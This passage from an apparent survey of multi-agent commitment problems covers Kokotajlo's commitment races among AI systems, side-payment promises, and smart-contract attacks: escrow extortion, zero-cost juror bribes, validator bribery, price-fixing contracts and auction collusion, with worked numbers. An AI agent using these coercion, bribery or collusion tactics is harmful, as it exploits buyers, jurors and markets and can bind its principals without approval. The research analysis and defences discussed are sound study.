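Before they play, A signs a contract under which it forfeits 2 if it swerves. Swerving now gives A 1 or −1, while going straight still gives it 5 or 0, so A will go straight whatever B does. If B sees the contract in time, it swerves and gets 1, while A gets 5 and forfeits nothing.

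If both sign such a contract at the same time, both go straight and get 0. Just having the option to sign can make both worse off on average. Without contracts, there is an equilibrium in which each agent swerves a third of the time. They crash in 44% of games and get 1.67 each on average. If each must instead choose whether to sign without knowing the other's decision, that choice is itself a game of Chicken, because a lone signer gets 5 and two signers get 0. In the corresponding equilibrium, each signs about 77% of the time, crashes rise to 62% and the average payoff falls to 1.15.

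The same thing can happen in the dataset job. The buyer locks up 100, which it forfeits if it pays more than 61, and the provider locks up 100, which it forfeits if it sells for less than 149. No price avoids both penalties, so they lose a deal worth 90.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that capable AI systems may rush into commitments like these. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent makes a threat if the victim will probably give in, and gives in to a credible threat because refusing would leave it worse off. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control the other.

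Which agent counts as committing first depends more on what the agents know than on when they act. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. Studying an opponent can therefore weaken an agent's position, which gives it a reason to commit before it has thought things through.

Even commitments to fairness can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that each resolve to punish bullying but use different rules for what counts as a fair share. Suppose A and B are dividing 6 units, and B can use at most 3. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives 3 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, so A receives 4 and B receives 2. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, their demands add up to 7, which is more than the 6 available.

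One objection is that an intelligent agent would see the danger of committing early and wait. Kokotajlo replies that waiting is better for the agents as a group, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the other. Another objection is that people rarely make devastating threats. He answers that an AI system can bind itself more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. A third objection is that an agent persuaded by the argument for committing early would fall for many other "act now" arguments and be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

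An agent might also protect itself by not simulating its opponent until it has made its own commitment. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 online post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed this approach, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that the approach might stop a small overlap between demands, like the extra 1 above, from escalating into disaster.

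The argument is informal, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big. The argument is weakest for agents that reliably refuse bad deals. If A knows that B will go straight even against a committed opponent, A gains nothing by signing the contract. But B then has to convince A that it would accept a payoff of 0 rather than 1, which also requires a commitment.

### Promises that each side makes alone

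Promising to pay the other side sounds friendlier than threatening it, but it can also destroy cooperation. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, let two players make binding promises of payment before they play this Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each promises the other 2 for cooperating, cooperation is never worse than defection, and both can end up with 2. But A can do better by changing its promise while B's still stands. Suppose A offers B 1.1 for each player that cooperates, itself included:

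| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A defects | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by defecting whatever B does, and B's best response is to cooperate, for a payoff of 0.1. A has raised its payoff from 2 to 2.9 but reduced the total payoff from 4 to 3. B could do the same to A, so the original pair of promises isn't stable.

More generally, a player that is the only one making promises can secure almost 3 by defecting and paying the other just over 1 to cooperate. Cooperation survives only if it gives each player at least that much, which here would take 6 in total when only 4 is available. The result depends on the exact payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0, a player can still secure only 3 as the only one making promises, so cooperation pays enough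 to survive.

Requiring both players to accept a contract changes this, because B would reject any contract that left it with 0.1 instead of 2. Side payments that both players accepted worked well for this reason in several of the experiments with language models. But Jackson and Wilkie warn that a player may still undo a signed contract by adding a promise of its own afterwards. They suggest a clause that rules out further contracts between the parties.

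Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, show that promising payments in small steps can achieve nearly as much as a right to reject. In one of their games, both players get 0 if they choose action A. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3, and if their actions differ, each loses 2. The first player promises to pay the second 1 if both choose B, and adds another 1 in each of five more rounds, until choosing B together gives the first player 4 and the second 3. If either player departs from the plan, the promises stop and both play A. Because each round's promise is capped at 1, no single promise is large enough to make A a bad response to A, so the threat to return to A stays credible.

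Except in a few degenerate cases, this method can achieve any division that maximises the total and leaves every player better off than in an existing equilibrium. As with programs that read each other's code, the players still have to settle on one.

### Taking the lead in someone else's game

On a blockchain, an agent can make binding commitments in a game that somebody else designed. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models deploying a smart contract as giving up some of one's own later moves. Whoever deploys first becomes the leader, and the others have to respond. Going first is never a disadvantage, since the leader can deploy an empty contract. The leader's contract can react to the followers' contracts, so it can punish them for making commitments the leader doesn't want.

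*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one agent has a coin and the other can trigger a nuclear war that would destroy both. Normally the first agent keeps the coin because the threat is not credible. If the second agent can deploy a contract that starts the war unless it receives the coin, the first agent hands over the coin. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (2023), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, compares such attacks to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

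A game resists these attacks if the equilibrium payoffs stay the same whatever order the parties deploy their contracts in. Landis and Schwartzbach tested two published escrow designs and found that only one does. In the vulnerable design, both sides put up a deposit and the seller publishes the file's fingerprint in advance. A buyer that disputes a file with the right fingerprint loses its deposit. With deposits of 40 in the dataset job, the attack works like this:

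1. The provider deploys a contract that will send the right file only if the buyer first commits to disputing it.
2. If the buyer refuses, the contract sends a wrong file. The buyer disputes it, recovers its money and ends with 0.
3. If the buyer complies, it gets a dataset worth 150 but loses the price of 100 and its deposit of 40. It ends with 10, so it complies.

The buyer has lost 40 of its 50 in profit. The provider earns the same as in an honest sale, and the analysis assumes it harms the buyer when doing so costs the provider nothing. A greedier provider could presumably demand most of the 40 to call off the attack.

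The attack works only if the buyer can also make binding commitments. A buyer without that ability would accept the good file once it arrived, so the provider would have nothing to demand. Giving an agent more power to commit can therefore make the agent easier to exploit.

The resistant design sends disputes to an oracle that sometimes makes mistakes. A provider that forces a false dispute might lose it, so the attack is unprofitable. Designers can check a two-party contract efficiently if each party sees every move, but the general problem is computationally hard.

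Sun and colleagues expect deployed agents to compete to become the leader, for example by flooding a network so that a mediator doesn't see the other agents' commitments. Most of the attacks are theoretical so far. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance*, Hajjar (2024) works out one in which the people who supply an exchange's funds use a contract and the threat of a rival copy of the exchange to pressure those who set its fees. Customers might welcome this threat if it kept fees down.

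### Bribes that cost nothing

A bribe, like the forfeit in Chicken, can work without ever being paid. Vitalik Buterin described such an attack in 2015. Suppose three jurors decide whether the provider delivered the dataset, and each earns 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A provider that delivered nothing locks 33 in a smart contract that promises 11 to each juror who votes "delivered" if that side loses.

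| | Majority votes "not delivered" | Majority votes "delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Juror votes "not delivered" | 10 | 0 |
| Juror votes "delivered" | 11 | 10 |

Voting "delivered" pays more either way. If all three jurors vote for the higher payoff, "delivered" wins, the contract returns the 33, and the provider collects 100 for no work. The attack fails if enough jurors care about the truth or expect a larger jury to overturn the verdict on appeal. It is also harder when a contract can't detect how each juror voted.

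Binding commitments can also target a blockchain's validators. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) shows that an adversary that commits first can make breaking Ethereum's rules more profitable for some participants than following them. It leaves open whether attacking would be the adversary's best strategy, and what happens if everyone can make such commitments.

If an escrow refunds the buyer at a deadline, the buyer could bribe validators to leave out the transaction that releases the money. At a bribe of $1 per 12-second Ethereum block, blocking the transaction for the last 10 minutes would cost $50, less than the price of the dataset. Blocking it for a day would cost $7,200, and a single validator that refused the bribe could let the transaction through. Releasing the money well before the deadline is therefore an easy defence.

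### Price-fixing that members can't cheat on

Sellers who agree to keep prices high usually face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each gains by undercutting the others. Courts don't enforce such agreements, so the sellers have to trust one another. A smart contract can replace that trust if it has access to their prices.

Suppose two providers can each clean the dataset for 60. Competition pushes the price down to about 60, and the buyer keeps almost all of the 90 that the job creates. Then each provider promises to pay the other 45 if it charges less than 150 while the other charges the full 150. At 150, each gets half the jobs and averages 45 per job. A provider that cuts its price to 149 gets every job and earns 89, but pays 45 and keeps 44. So neither undercuts the other, and the buyer's gain falls to zero.

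Jackson and Wilkie prove that such promises are stable when two firms compete on price, even if each firm makes its promise alone. The promises aren't stable when two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Each firm could earn so much by paying the other to stay out of the market that the monopoly profit is too small to give both that amount. With three or more such firms, promises can support collusion again.

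Buyers can also use contracts to collude. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) analyse auctions of identical items in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. Suppose two items are for sale and three bidders value an item at 80, 100 and 120. The two highest bidders would normally pay just over 80 each. Instead, the highest-value bidder deploys a contract that bids two cents if both others commit to bidding one cent, and bids as usual otherwise.

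| Bidder's value | Normal gain | Average gain if all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 | 50 |
| 120 | 40 | 120 |

The other two draw lots for the second item, and both prefer an even chance of getting it almost free. The auctioneer's revenue falls from about 160 to three cents. The calculation assumes that bidders know one another's values, and the basic attack fails if those values are far apart. A minimum price of 70 would preserve most of the auctioneer's revenue.

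In a related model, *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) finds an equilibrium in which one vendor deploys a contract, its competitors comply and the buyer gains nothing.

### What the remedies give up

Requiring **mutual consent** to contracts works well against threats. Suppose the agents in Chicken can vote on all contracts before playing, and a single objection voids them. B rejects A's forfeit because B would get 1 with it, compared with an average of 1.67 without contracts. Both accept a contract under which each forfeits 3 for going straight, since both then swerve and get 3. But Geffner and colleagues consider a right to void other players' binding contracts unrealistic in most settings, and on an open blockchain anyone can deploy a contract without asking. A strict consent rule would also block useful one-sided promises, such as a provider's deposit that reassures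 every future customer. It also doesn't prevent price-fixing, because the providers all consent and the buyer has no vote.

**Limits on what contracts may depend on** have broader effects. A price-fixing contract depends on competitors' prices, and a bribery contract depends on votes. Sealed prices and secret ballots hide that information, but they also make it harder for customers to compare offers and for outsiders to check a jury. A ban on contracts that respond to other contracts would stop the attack on the escrow, but would also rule out programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. The ban would also be hard to enforce because, as Landis and Schwartzbach point out, a threatening contract can check whether the victim's contract matches one exact text without analyzing what it does.

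A milder approach excludes only implausible commitments. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) does this with a condition based on "safe play", the action with the best worst-case payoff (swerving, in Chicken). It finds that smart contracts can support efficient investments that would not otherwise be equilibria, so a complete ban would give up those benefits.

Disclosure lets customers and regulators find harmful contracts. A price-fixing agreement in public code is good evidence against its members, though it is useful only if someone can identify and penalise the operators. But publicity also helps threats and bribes work, because a target has to know about one to give in to it. Reporting commitments privately to a regulator avoids some of this problem, but requires trusting the regulator with trade secrets.

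**Simultaneous commitment** removes the advantage of going first. If agents submit sealed contracts and open them together, no contract can respond to another. But this also prevents conditional cooperation, and in Chicken it produces the 62% crash rate. As with the double-deposit escrow, an agent that wants to make a threat can get around the seal by revealing its contract early.

Principals can protect themselves without waiting for a platform to adopt any of these rules. A permission system can stop an agent from deploying or signing contracts that its principal hasn't approved. This prevents the provider in the escrow attack from making the buyer's agent commit to a false dispute, but the agent also misses good contracts that its principal is too slow to approve.
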